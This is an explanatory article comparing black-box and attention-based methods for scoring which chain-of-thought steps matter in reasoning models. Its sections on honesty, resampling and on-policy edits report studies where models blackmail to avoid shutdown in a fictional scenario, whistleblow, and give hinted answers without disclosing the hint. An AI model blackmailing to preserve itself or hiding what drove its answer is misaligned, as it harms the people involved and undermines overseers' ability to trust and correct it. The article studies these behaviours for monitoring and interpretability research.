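# Comparing black-box intervention and white-box attention methods for finding the important steps in chain-of-thought reasoning

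## What it means for a reasoning step to be important

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A trace is one chain of thought written for one prompt. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) found that a 14-billion-parameter open model from DeepSeek averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens per trace on ten hard mathematics problems. Some of those sentences restate the question, some repeat a check the model has already made, and a few change the approach. Several families of methods score each sentence by how much it matters.

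Reading a reasoning trace is a poor substitute for measuring how much each step affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem on which a model wrote two sentences, almost the same in appearance, about possibly having made a mistake. The first was about the problem setup, and the model's chance of ending at its eventual answer did not change. The second was about the coordinates of one point, where the model then found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

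### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process. The probability of a sentence is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

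Because the draws are random, the same prompt gives different traces on different runs. A researcher can cut a trace at any point and let the model continue from there. Each continuation to a final answer is a rollout, and a hundred rollouts from one point give a reasonable estimate of how likely each answer is, given the text so far.

Later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention. Each layer of the model contains a number of attention heads. For the token it is working on, a head computes a query vector $\mathbf{q}$ and compares it with a key vector for each earlier token. The better the match, the larger the weight on that token. The head's output is the weighted sum of the earlier tokens' value vectors:

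$$\mathbf{a} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}\mathbf{K}^T}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right)\mathbf{V}$$

Here the rows of $\mathbf{K}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are the key and value vectors, $d_K$ is the length of a key vector, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and sum to one. Through attention, a sentence from 3,000 tokens back can influence the current token directly, or indirectly by influencing the sentences in between. The DeepSeek model has 48 layers of 40 heads each, so every token has 1,920 separate sets of weights.

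Most of this research scores the importance of individual sentences. A single token rarely expresses a complete thought, and a trace contains thousands of them, while a paragraph may contain a plan, a calculation and a correction. Bogdan and colleagues argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens, are less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps, and often match the steps a language model identifies when asked to divide up the reasoning. Du and colleagues, however, split traces only at blank lines, while Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, split at blank lines and at sentence-ending punctuation. Even a sentence can be too small a unit. Nikankin and colleagues found that changing a single step often had no measurable effect, so they removed steps in groups.

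### Two measures: KL divergence and rank correlation

Many importance scores compare two probability distributions, one with a step in place and one without it. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible outcomes $a$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose that without a certain sentence the rollouts split evenly between the answers 19 and 20, and that with it they split 90 to 10 in favour of 19. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the first distribution from the second is about 0.51. It would be the same if the sentence had shifted the split to 90 to 10 in favour of 20 because, as Du and colleagues point out, KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. It can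 also grow when probability moves among answers that are of no interest. The order of the two distributions matters too, and swapping them in this example lowers the divergence to about 0.37.

Comparing two methods calls for a different measure, because their scores are on different scales. An average attention weight of 0.03 and a KL divergence of 0.5 have no common unit. Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$ (rho), ignores the scales. It ranks the steps by each method's scores and correlates the two sets of ranks, giving 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and something near 0 for unrelated orders. If two methods rank four steps identically except that they swap the top two, $\rho$ is 0.8. Every rank affects $\rho$, including those at the bottom, which matters when most steps in a trace have little effect. In one small model that Du and colleagues tested, only 1.8% of steps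 clearly shifted the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. A rank correlation over such a trace mostly reflects the order of steps that have almost no effect.

### Access and intervention are separate questions

A black-box method uses only the model's inputs, its outputs and the probabilities of those outputs. A white-box method reads or changes what happens inside the model. Either kind of method can intervene, meaning that it deliberately changes something and measures the effect, or only observe. People often confuse these two distinctions and assume that looking inside a model automatically gets closer to the causes of its behavior.

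Four methods show how the two overlap. Bogdan and colleagues use resampling, attention weights and attention suppression. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) uses deletion with log probabilities.

| Method | Access | Intervenes or observes | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Black-box | Intervenes | Has the model write a different sentence at that point and continue, then compares the final answers |
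| Deletion with log probabilities | Black-box | Intervenes | Removes a sentence and checks how probable the original later text still is |
| Reading attention weights | White-box | Observes | Averages the attention that later sentences pay to a sentence |
| Attention suppression | White-box | Intervenes | Blocks all later attention to a sentence and compares the predictions for later tokens |

The remaining combination, black-box observation, means reading the trace or having another language model read it. Nikankin and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify steps as removable or non-removable, and its accuracy was at most 60%.

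The definition of "black-box" is slightly unclear. Wei and colleagues call their method black-box although it needs log probabilities, but they classify log probabilities as white-box access in the caption to their survey of methods. The most useful place to draw the line is at the model's internals, so log probabilities count as outputs and a method that needs only outputs is black-box.

Resampling and reading attention weights differ both in the access to the model they need and in whether they intervene on the reasoning, so if their results disagree, we can't tell which difference is responsible. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoid this problem by intervening in both of the conditions they compare. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, follow chains of made-up facts and state each intermediate result. Then they replaced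 one intermediate result with another, either in the text or only in the model's internal activations at the place where it stated the result. They counted a step as load-bearing if the final answer switched to the one implied by the replacement. This happened 88.2% of the time when they edited the text and 76.9% of the time when they patched the activations.

The paper concludes that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps. That may be right, but in the paper's own control, patching the underlying fact in the prompt flipped the answer only 83% of the time. The paper treats this result as the upper limit for patching, so part of the gap could come from the limits of that technique.

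### The meanings of "important"

A trace that Bogdan and colleagues analysed illustrates the differences. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, by counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. At sentence 13 it started converting the number to decimal, which gave 419,430 and led it to the correct answer, 19. It then spent about 25 more sentences reconciling 19 with 20.

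A step may be important because it *changes the final answer*. Sentence 13 is a clear example, since the share of rollouts ending in 19 rose steeply once it was included. But "the answer" can mean either the correct answer or the one this trace reached, and these differ whenever the model is wrong. Du and colleagues mostly measure a step's effect on the answer reached, because they want to explain what the model did, while Nikankin and colleagues measure its effect on correctness.

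A step may instead *change later sentences*, and it can affect much of the later text without changing the answer. In sentence 12 the model decided to recheck its figure of 20. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to that sentence, the effect was unusually large on two much later sentences, one noting a conflict between 19 and 20 and the other attributing it to the leading zero. The model had already reached 19 and checked it before it wrote that explanation.

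A step can also be important because it is needed. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a trace that ended in the right answer, replaces one step with a corrupted version, and has a model rewrite the rest. The step's necessity is the probability that the new answer is wrong. Du and colleagues give a case where a step is needed but has no measured effect on the final answer. A strong model evaluates a long true-or-false expression that it gets right every time, and the step that works out one sub-expression is logically necessary. Yet cutting the trace just before that step and letting the model continue has zero effect, because the model writes an equivalent step again. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a step's semantic or structural necessity and its importance for behaviour, and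 uses it to sort methods for finding unnecessary reasoning.

A step, or a set of steps, may also be *enough* to reach the answer. Suppose a model asked for 99² + 99 + 1 calculates 9,801 + 99 + 1 = 9,901 and then confirms the result by a second method. Either method is enough, so neither is needed if the other is present. To test single steps for both properties, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make small random changes to the numbers in a step and measure how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this with the preceding steps intact to test whether the step is needed, and again with the numbers in those steps altered to test whether the step is enough on its own. The two scores often differed for the same step.

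A sentence that states the answer, such as "The answer is 9,901", is trivially sufficient. Nikankin and colleagues exclude such sentences and also require that the steps they keep be something the model could plausibly have written. Their best method found sufficient subsets that averaged 18% to 31% of the steps they considered, depending on the model and problem set.

Finally, a step may be *used on this particular trace*, even if the model would have reached the same answer without it. Wei and colleagues try to measure this by holding the trace fixed and asking which earlier sentences made its later sentences probable, because a user sees one specific trace and wants that one explained. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view, that claims about causes need the distribution of traces because a single trace is only one draw from it. Both aims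 are reasonable, but they involve different quantities, so a step can score high on one and low on the other without any measurement error.

All of these are also matters of degree. Nikankin and colleagues describe importance as continuous, but in their classification experiments they label and use only the steps at the two extremes.

Which meaning of importance to use depends on the purpose. People who shorten traces to save compute need to know which steps they can remove. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on traces with the lowest-scoring half removed, and its average trace on a mathematics benchmark fell from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy. Their abstract reports a 66% reduction, but that figure appears to be the share of tokens that remained. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) scores steps for a similar purpose. Someone debugging a wrong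 answer needs to know the direction of each step's effect, to find where the chance of a correct answer fell.

People who monitor reasoning traces for misbehaviour want to find the sentences that led to a decision. Macar and colleagues studied four models in a fictional scenario that encourages blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the models resorted to blackmail, while sentences laying out a plan had a larger effect. Mentions of self-preservation may still be a useful warning sign.

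### Importance and honesty

The word "faithfulness" can mean that the written reasoning represents the model's hidden computation or that the written steps contribute to the answer. Wei and colleagues separate these two senses. Importance scores address the second sense, whether a step contributes to the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) sets out four requirements for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation. The steps must be causally relevant, so that altering them would alter the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, meaning it discloses every critical cause. It should also be sound, though the paper relaxes this requirement because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Importance scores can help assess relevance and dependence, but not completeness, because a score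 for each sentence in the trace cannot reveal a cause that the trace leaves out.

A reasoning step can strongly affect a model's answer without revealing why the model wrote it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and picked out 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and pasted longer and longer pieces of each trace after the same question. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the pieces got longer, and the increase was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence.

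A step can also look important but have no measurable effect on the answer. Du and colleagues asked a small model for moral judgements on everyday disputes, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of traces without the cue, compared with 15% of traces with it. In most of the cued traces, the answer was nearly settled before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that openly mentioned the cue could have no measurable importance.

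## Black-box interventions: resampling, deleting and interrupting

The main black-box interventions differ in what replaces the original text and in how much the model writes before the researcher measures anything. Those choices can reverse the ranking of steps, even for the same model and traces.

### Interrupting the model and demanding an answer

The procedure that takes the least compute is to stop the model partway through its trace and make it answer. Bogdan and colleagues used this as a baseline. They cut each trace at every sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and the start of an answer box, and sampled 100 answers at each cut. The forced-answer importance of a sentence is the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after it. Each answer is only a few tokens long, so sampling a hundred of them takes far less compute than generating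 a hundred full rollouts.

Forced answers show what the model can answer without further reasoning, which may be quite different from what it would answer if it kept going. Suppose a problem needs a certain calculation and the model nearly always does it, but late in the trace. Every answer forced before the calculation will be wrong, so the earlier sentences all look useless, including the one that proposes the calculation. This happened with sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, which proposed converting the number to decimal. Forcing an answer there didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet converted anything.

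Forced answers gave the highest scores to calculations, while resampling gave higher scores to sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty. Forcing an answer is still a sensible way to find out when a model has settled on one.

### Resampling a step

Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence $S_i$ in a trace, Bogdan and colleagues do the following:

1. They keep the text before $S_i$ and sample 100 rollouts. Each rollout starts with a newly written sentence, $T_i$, in the place of $S_i$.
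2. They keep $S_i$ as well and sample 100 rollouts from the point just after it.
3. They compute the KL divergence between the final answers without $S_i$ and the final answers with it.

The result is the sentence's resampling importance:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

Here $A_i$ is the final answer when $S_i$ is kept, and $A'_i$ is the final answer when the model writes that sentence again. The rollouts that keep $S_i$ also serve as the rollouts in which the model rewrites $S_{i+1}$, so each sentence needs only 100 new rollouts.

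When a sentence is resampled, the model often writes the same thing in other words. For example, one resample of sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which restates the original plan. A rollout that starts this way doesn't show what would have happened without the plan.

Counterfactual importance leaves such rollouts out. An embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, compares each $T_i$ with $S_i$. A rollout counts only if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below 0.8, the median for all such pairs in the data. Writing $T_i \not\approx S_i$ for "different in meaning", the definition is

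$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

Suppose that with a certain sentence in place, 80% of rollouts answer 19 and 20% answer 20. When a sentence with a different meaning replaces it, 40% answer 19 and 60% answer 20. The counterfactual importance is

$$0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx -0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38 \text{ nats}$$

(a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give).

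Now suppose the model restates the same idea in 90% of its attempts, with the same effect as the original sentence. Without the filter, the share answering 19 is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%, and the divergence falls to about 0.005 nats. The sentence matters as much as before, but its score is about eighty times smaller. Bogdan and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps rewriting. In this example it underestimates their importance, because the repeats make the two distributions more similar.

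The filter has a price, because it throws data away. If all 100 replacement rollouts survive, the standard error of the 40-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6 percentage points. If only 10 survive, the second denominator becomes 10 and the standard error rises to 16 points. A 95% interval for the difference then runs from roughly 9 to 71 points. The paper itself warns that estimates become unreliable below about ten surviving rollouts. Calculations and restatements of the problem are the sentences that the model is most likely to repeat, so their scores tend to be the noisiest.

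Sampling noise also pushes the scores up. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, and KL divergence cannot be negative, so a sentence with no effect still gets a positive score on average. With two possible answers, that average is about 0.01 nats for 100 rollouts on each side and about 0.055 nats if only 10 replacements remain. If an answer appears among the replacements but never among the rollouts that keep the sentence, the divergence is infinite unless the researcher smooths the counts.

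The filter also measures difference crudely. Its threshold is the median, so it labels about half of all sentence pairs as different, regardless of what they mean. Embeddings can place two sentences close together when they differ only in one number, so the filter can miss a replacement that gives a calculation a different result, even though that replacement might change the answer.

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Planning and uncertainty sentences scored higher than calculations and recalled facts, and the ordering was the same for an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama. Both models were tested on problems where their answers varied a lot, which is where resampling works best.

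The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. An average trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout is roughly as long as the part of the trace it replaces, the model must generate around 30 million tokens to analyze a 4,200-token trace.

### Measuring the effect on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how a sentence affects later ones. For a later sentence $F$ in the original trace, Bogdan and colleagues define

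$$\text{importance}(S_i \to F) = P(F \text{ occurs} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(F \text{ occurs} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

$F$ "occurs" in a rollout if any sentence in that rollout has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to $F$. The score is positive if $S_i$ makes $F$ more likely and negative if it makes $F$ less likely. The pseudocode accompanying the formula leaves out the filter for different meanings, so anyone repeating the analysis has to decide whether to apply it.

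In one of their examples, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model's plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. After subtracting its two totals, the model remarked that the difference seemed large, which raised the probability of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32 each. An earlier sentence adding up the 4s lowered the probability of one of those checks by 0.22.

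These scores need no extra rollouts, but they depend on the embedding model both to decide whether the replacement is different and to decide whether $F$ has occurred. Stock phrases such as "let me check that again" are easy to match almost anywhere in a trace, so a match may be a different check.

### Advantage, a measure with a sign

Because KL divergence has no direction, Du and colleagues use advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards. They give each completed trace a reward of 1 or 0. The value $V(s)$ of a partial trace $s$ is the probability that a rollout from it earns the reward, and the advantage of adding a step $a$ is the change in that probability:

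$$A(s,a) = V(s \circ a) - V(s)$$

where $s \circ a$ is the partial trace with the step added. The reward can be for a correct answer or, in what the paper calls self-advantage, for the answer that the original trace reached. In a trace that ends in a wrong answer, the step that caused the error has a positive self-advantage and a negative advantage for correctness.

Advantage does not filter the fresh sentences by meaning, so it is a signed counterpart of resampling importance, not counterfactual importance. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the fresh sentences repeat the original idea and have the same effect, the advantage equals the filtered difference multiplied by $1-\lambda$. In the example with 90% repeats, the filtered difference is 0.40, so the advantage is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, and the value of the answer 19 rises from 76% to 80%.

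Du and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a step the model was bound to write doesn't change the forecast of where the trace will end, and a score near zero reflects that. They also point out that counterfactual importance becomes very noisy in these cases, because hardly any different replacements exist. The disagreement is about what to measure. Advantage measures how much a step changed the forecast compared with what the model would usually have written, while counterfactual importance measures how the outcome would have differed if the model had written something else, however unlikely that was.

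Because the value after one step is the value before the next, the advantages in a trace sum to the final value minus the starting value. For self-advantage the final value is 1, so the sum is small when the starting value is already close to 1, as is common on problems that are easy for the model. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a correct answer was more likely than not throughout 24% of traces with thinking mode off and 61% with it on.

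Du and colleagues estimated advantage with 50 rollouts per step, half as many as the resampling above, but still left out thinking-mode traces of more than 600 steps. With 50 rollouts, a single comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more in the worst case, so they pooled neighbouring steps. Advantage also misses shifts between answers that earn no reward. If the researcher rewards only the answer 19, a step that moves rollouts from 20 to 21 scores zero.

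For yes-or-no decisions, a signed difference is easy to use and can take much less compute. Macar and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. They wrote 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the results over clusters of similar sentences. For one résumé, sentences restating that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a refusal but had a tiny effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. These averages describe types of sentence, so they can't show what a particular sentence did in a particular trace.

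### When a removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence does not stop the model from expressing the same idea later in the trace. If the model doesn't write "I should check for leading zeros" at one point, it may write it three sentences later and reach the same final answer, which makes the original sentence look unimportant even if the idea is essential.

Macar and colleagues measure how persistent an idea is by removing it repeatedly. They resample from the position of the sentence that expresses it, then search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample from the match's position. They repeat this until the idea no longer reappears or they reach a fixed limit. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

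They then define counterfactual++ importance, which compares the original outcomes only with rollouts from which the idea is absent all the way to the end:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

The blackmail experiment used 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models, with 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for every type of sentence, but counterfactual++ importance separated planning sentences from self-preservation sentences, which scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Self-preservation was also the easiest idea to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds of resampling.

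The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for planning. A model can easily write a blackmail email without saying that it wants to survive, but it can hardly write one without some sentence that plans it. Selecting rollouts with no planning sentence therefore also selects rollouts in which the model decided against blackmail, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and this may explain some of the high score for planning sentences. The repeated rounds also add computation, which Macar and colleagues call the main limitation of resampling. For now, the method suits offline analysis better than live monitoring.

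### On-policy and off-policy edits

Resampling replaces a step with one the model generates at that point, so the replacement is on-policy. A sentence written by hand or copied from elsewhere is off-policy, and the model may continue as if it were absent, which makes the step look less important than it is.

Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences into models' reasoning traces to dissuade them from blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, questioned the approach or called for a pause. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy version, they sampled many candidate sentences at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. They inserted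 the sentences at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace, and random positions gave similar results.

The off-policy insertions mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy insertions had larger effects and, for some types of sentence, eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and recorded whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. The table shows, as percentages, how often the model ignored the sentence and how often it changed its plan, including results from a repeat of the test on mathematics problems.

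| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored / changed plan | Whistleblowing: ignored / changed plan | Mathematics: ignored / changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 / 64.7 | 14.0 / 78.5 | 9.2 / 64.7 |
| Another model's trace | 26.1 / 64.2 | 25.7 / 70.5 | 24.2 / 49.9 |
| Same model, another context | 27.6 / 62.0 | 17.8 / 77.8 | 22.5 / 48.6 |
| Resampled in place (on-policy) | 11.4 / 67.4 | 7.1 / 87.4 | 32.3 / 55.1 |

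In both decision scenarios, the model ignored on-policy sentences less often than off-policy ones. In mathematics, it ignored handwritten sentences least often and on-policy sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that this is because a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The case against off-policy edits is therefore strong for open-ended decisions but much weaker for mathematics, which most studies of step importance use.

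It is also unclear why on-policy sentences work better. They fit the text around them, but they may also be more specific, since a doubt generated in context tends to be about something in particular, while a handwritten sentence such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. The researchers also had an AI agent write insertions while checking their probability under the model. These were still less effective than resampled sentences, so high probability alone is evidently not enough to make an insertion as effective.

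On-policy editing also has a practical limit. If the model never expresses doubt at a certain point, sampling there won't produce an expression of doubt to insert.

### Deleting steps from a fixed trace

AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, generates no new text at all. The pieces that it deletes, called units, can be steps of the reasoning, parts of the final answer or sentences of the prompt. The algorithm has three stages:

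1. Make copies of the prompt and trace, each with one unit deleted.
2. Run the model over every copy, and over the original, and record the log probability of each remaining unit, averaged over its tokens.
3. For each unit of the output, fit a linear model that predicts its log probability from which earlier units are present.

With $z_j = 1$ if earlier unit $j$ is present and 0 if it is not, the model for unit $t$ is

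$$\text{mean log probability of unit } t \;\approx\; \gamma_t + \sum_{j<t} \beta_{j,t}\, z_j$$

The coefficient $\beta_{j,t}$ is the importance of unit $j$ for unit $t$. The default version deletes one unit at a time, which gives just enough observations to determine the coefficients, so each fitted coefficient equals the drop in log probability when unit $j$ is deleted. If a sentence's tokens average a log probability of −0.2 in the full trace and −0.5 without unit $j$, the coefficient is 0.3, and the typical token is about 26% less probable without unit $j$.

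Fitting a model becomes useful when the deletions overlap. A second version of the method doubles the number of copies by also deleting randomly chosen pairs of units. For a trace with 150 units, this covers 150 of the 11,175 possible pairs. Adding the pairs improved the method's scores only slightly.

The main advantage of this method is speed. One pass over a copy of the trace with one unit deleted gives the effect on every later unit, so 150 units need about 150 passes, and the model doesn't have to generate any text. But the method requires the log probabilities of a given text, which researchers can't get from the model's answers alone. It can also show how much the reasoning relies on the prompt. Wei and colleagues found that this reliance is high at the start, falls, and usually rises again in the middle or later part of the trace, perhaps because the model is checking its answer against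 the question.

Repetition causes problems for deletion because all the later text stays in place. In the trace about 66666, sentence 32 calculates 419,430 and sentence 33 repeats it. If either sentence is deleted, later sentences can still copy the number from the other, so both are likely to get low scores. Deleting pairs doesn't fully solve this, because the linear model adds up separate contributions and cannot represent a case where either sentence is enough. The paper lists the limits of linear equations and of single deletions among its weaknesses.

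Deletion is also an off-policy edit. It can leave a conclusion without its premise, and the later words may become less probable simply because the text no longer makes sense. A large drop in their probability also doesn't mean that the final answer would change. If the model could continue from the gap, it might redo the deleted step and reach the same answer.

### Changing the numbers in a step

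The True-Thinking Score of Zhao and colleagues combines a small edit with a forced answer. They add a random offset of between −3 and 3, never zero, to the numbers in a step, then append "The final result is" and read off the model's confidence in the answer $y^*$ that it gives after the full trace. Let $s$ be the original step, $s'$ the altered one, $C$ the steps before it and $C'$ those steps with their own numbers altered. The score is

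$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

The first difference tests whether the step is needed, and the second tests whether it is enough on its own. For example, altering a step that repeats a correct calculation might lower the model's confidence only from 0.97 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are altered too. The score is the average of the two differences, 0.21. Almost all of it comes from the second, so a method that tested only for necessity would rate the step as unimportant.

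Zhao and colleagues call steps that affect the prediction "true-thinking" steps and those with almost no effect "decorative", and they count scores of 0.005 or less as minimal. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B scored that low, compared with about 35% for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores are rare, and only 6.4% of the steps written by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harder problems scored above 0.3.

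Some of the decorative steps look like careful checks. In one trace, a smaller Nvidia model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then verified the result. Altering the numbers made the verification nonsensical, but the model's confidence in cot *x* changed by less than one part in a hundred billion. Most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but calculations are very common in mathematical traces, so that count alone doesn't show that they are decorative more often than other steps.

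The score takes little compute, at about four short evaluations per step, but like every forced-answer method it can't detect when a step matters because of what it leads the model to write next. Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace would probably count as decorative, since the model could not yet give the right answer with or without it. Another difficulty is that Zhao and colleagues delete steps with no numbers, so a single scale mixes two rather different interventions. For commonsense questions, they instead had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of the steps, for example changing "bookstores" to "train stations".

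Calling a step "decorative" also goes beyond what the test can establish. A model given the incorrect step 6 × 65,536 = 393,218 may correct the error and continue with the right figure. Its answer then won't change, even if it would have used the correct calculation. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as an approximate probe that may miss some causal routes.

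## Attention-based methods: reading attention and blocking it

Resampling one trace can require generating tens of millions of tokens. Reading attention weights takes far less computation, because the model produces all of them in a single pass over the finished text. Bogdan and colleagues examine these weights on the hypothesis that later sentences attend more to important sentences. They also block attention to one sentence at a time and measure what changes.

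### Building the receiver-head score

A 4,200-token trace contains nearly nine million pairs of a token and an earlier token, and each of the model's 1,920 heads has a weight for every pair. Bogdan and colleagues reduce all this to one number per sentence:

1. For each head, they average the attention weights between the tokens of every two sentences. This gives a sentence-by-sentence matrix, with a row for each attending sentence and a column for each attended one.
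2. They average each column over the later sentences that are at least four sentences away, so that ordinary attention to nearby text doesn't dominate.
3. They measure how strongly each head concentrates on a few sentences, using a statistic called kurtosis, and rank the heads by it. The heads at the top are the receiver heads.
4. They average the column values from step 2 over the top heads, often the top 16. The result is the sentence's receiver-head score.

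If $a^h_{m \to n}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $n$ when processing token $m$, the first two steps compute

$$v_i^h = \frac{1}{|L_i|}\sum_{j \in L_i}\;\frac{1}{|S_i|\,|S_j|}\sum_{m \in S_j}\sum_{n \in S_i} a^h_{m \to n}$$

where $L_i$ is the set of later sentences far enough from sentence $S_i$, and $|S_i|$ is the number of tokens in $S_i$. The score is the mean of $v_i^h$ over the chosen heads. (The appendices describe leaving out the four nearest sentences, which would make the minimum distance five.)

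Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. For a head's values $v_1, \dots, v_n$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{v_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a head gives a high value to half of a trace's 100 sentences and a low value to the other half, the kurtosis is 1. If only two sentences get the high value, the kurtosis is about 48, whether those two get twice as much attention as the others or fifty times as much. Kurtosis therefore shows that a few sentences stand out but not by how much. The largest possible value also grows with the length of the trace. A single outlier gives a kurtosis of about 48 among 50 sentences and about 198 among 200, so long traces can have more influence on which heads rank highest.

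Averaging over tokens also lowers a long sentence's score when only a few of its tokens receive attention. If a single number receives 20% of the attention from later text and the rest of its sentence receives none, the sentence's average is 0.04 if it has five tokens and 0.01 if it has twenty.

### What the receiver heads attend to

The same heads tend to be receiver heads across different problems. When Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems, the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67.

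The receiver heads also tend to focus on the same sentences. The average correlation between two heads' sentence values was 0.60 for the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, compared with 0.45 for randomly selected heads. Most of the agreement among receiver heads therefore isn't specific to them and may come from something that affects nearly every head, such as a sentence's position.

Sentences that make a plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work got the highest scores, and calculations got very little attention. In the base-16 trace, the high-scoring sentences mostly started a calculation or stated a key conclusion, so they divided the trace into recognisable stages. The same types of sentence scored high in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, but the differences between types were clearer with the top 64 heads than with the top 16. The method does not fix the number of heads.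 Bogdan and colleagues used 16 to compare sentence types, 32 for the base-16 trace, and 64 when they compared the scores with resampling and found a weak correlation.

Other researchers have started to use the score to label sentences. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) labels the highest-scoring sentences in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's traces as "thought anchors", Bogdan and colleagues' term for sentences with outsized importance. Any bias in the score carries over into these labels.

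### Why a large weight need not mean a large influence

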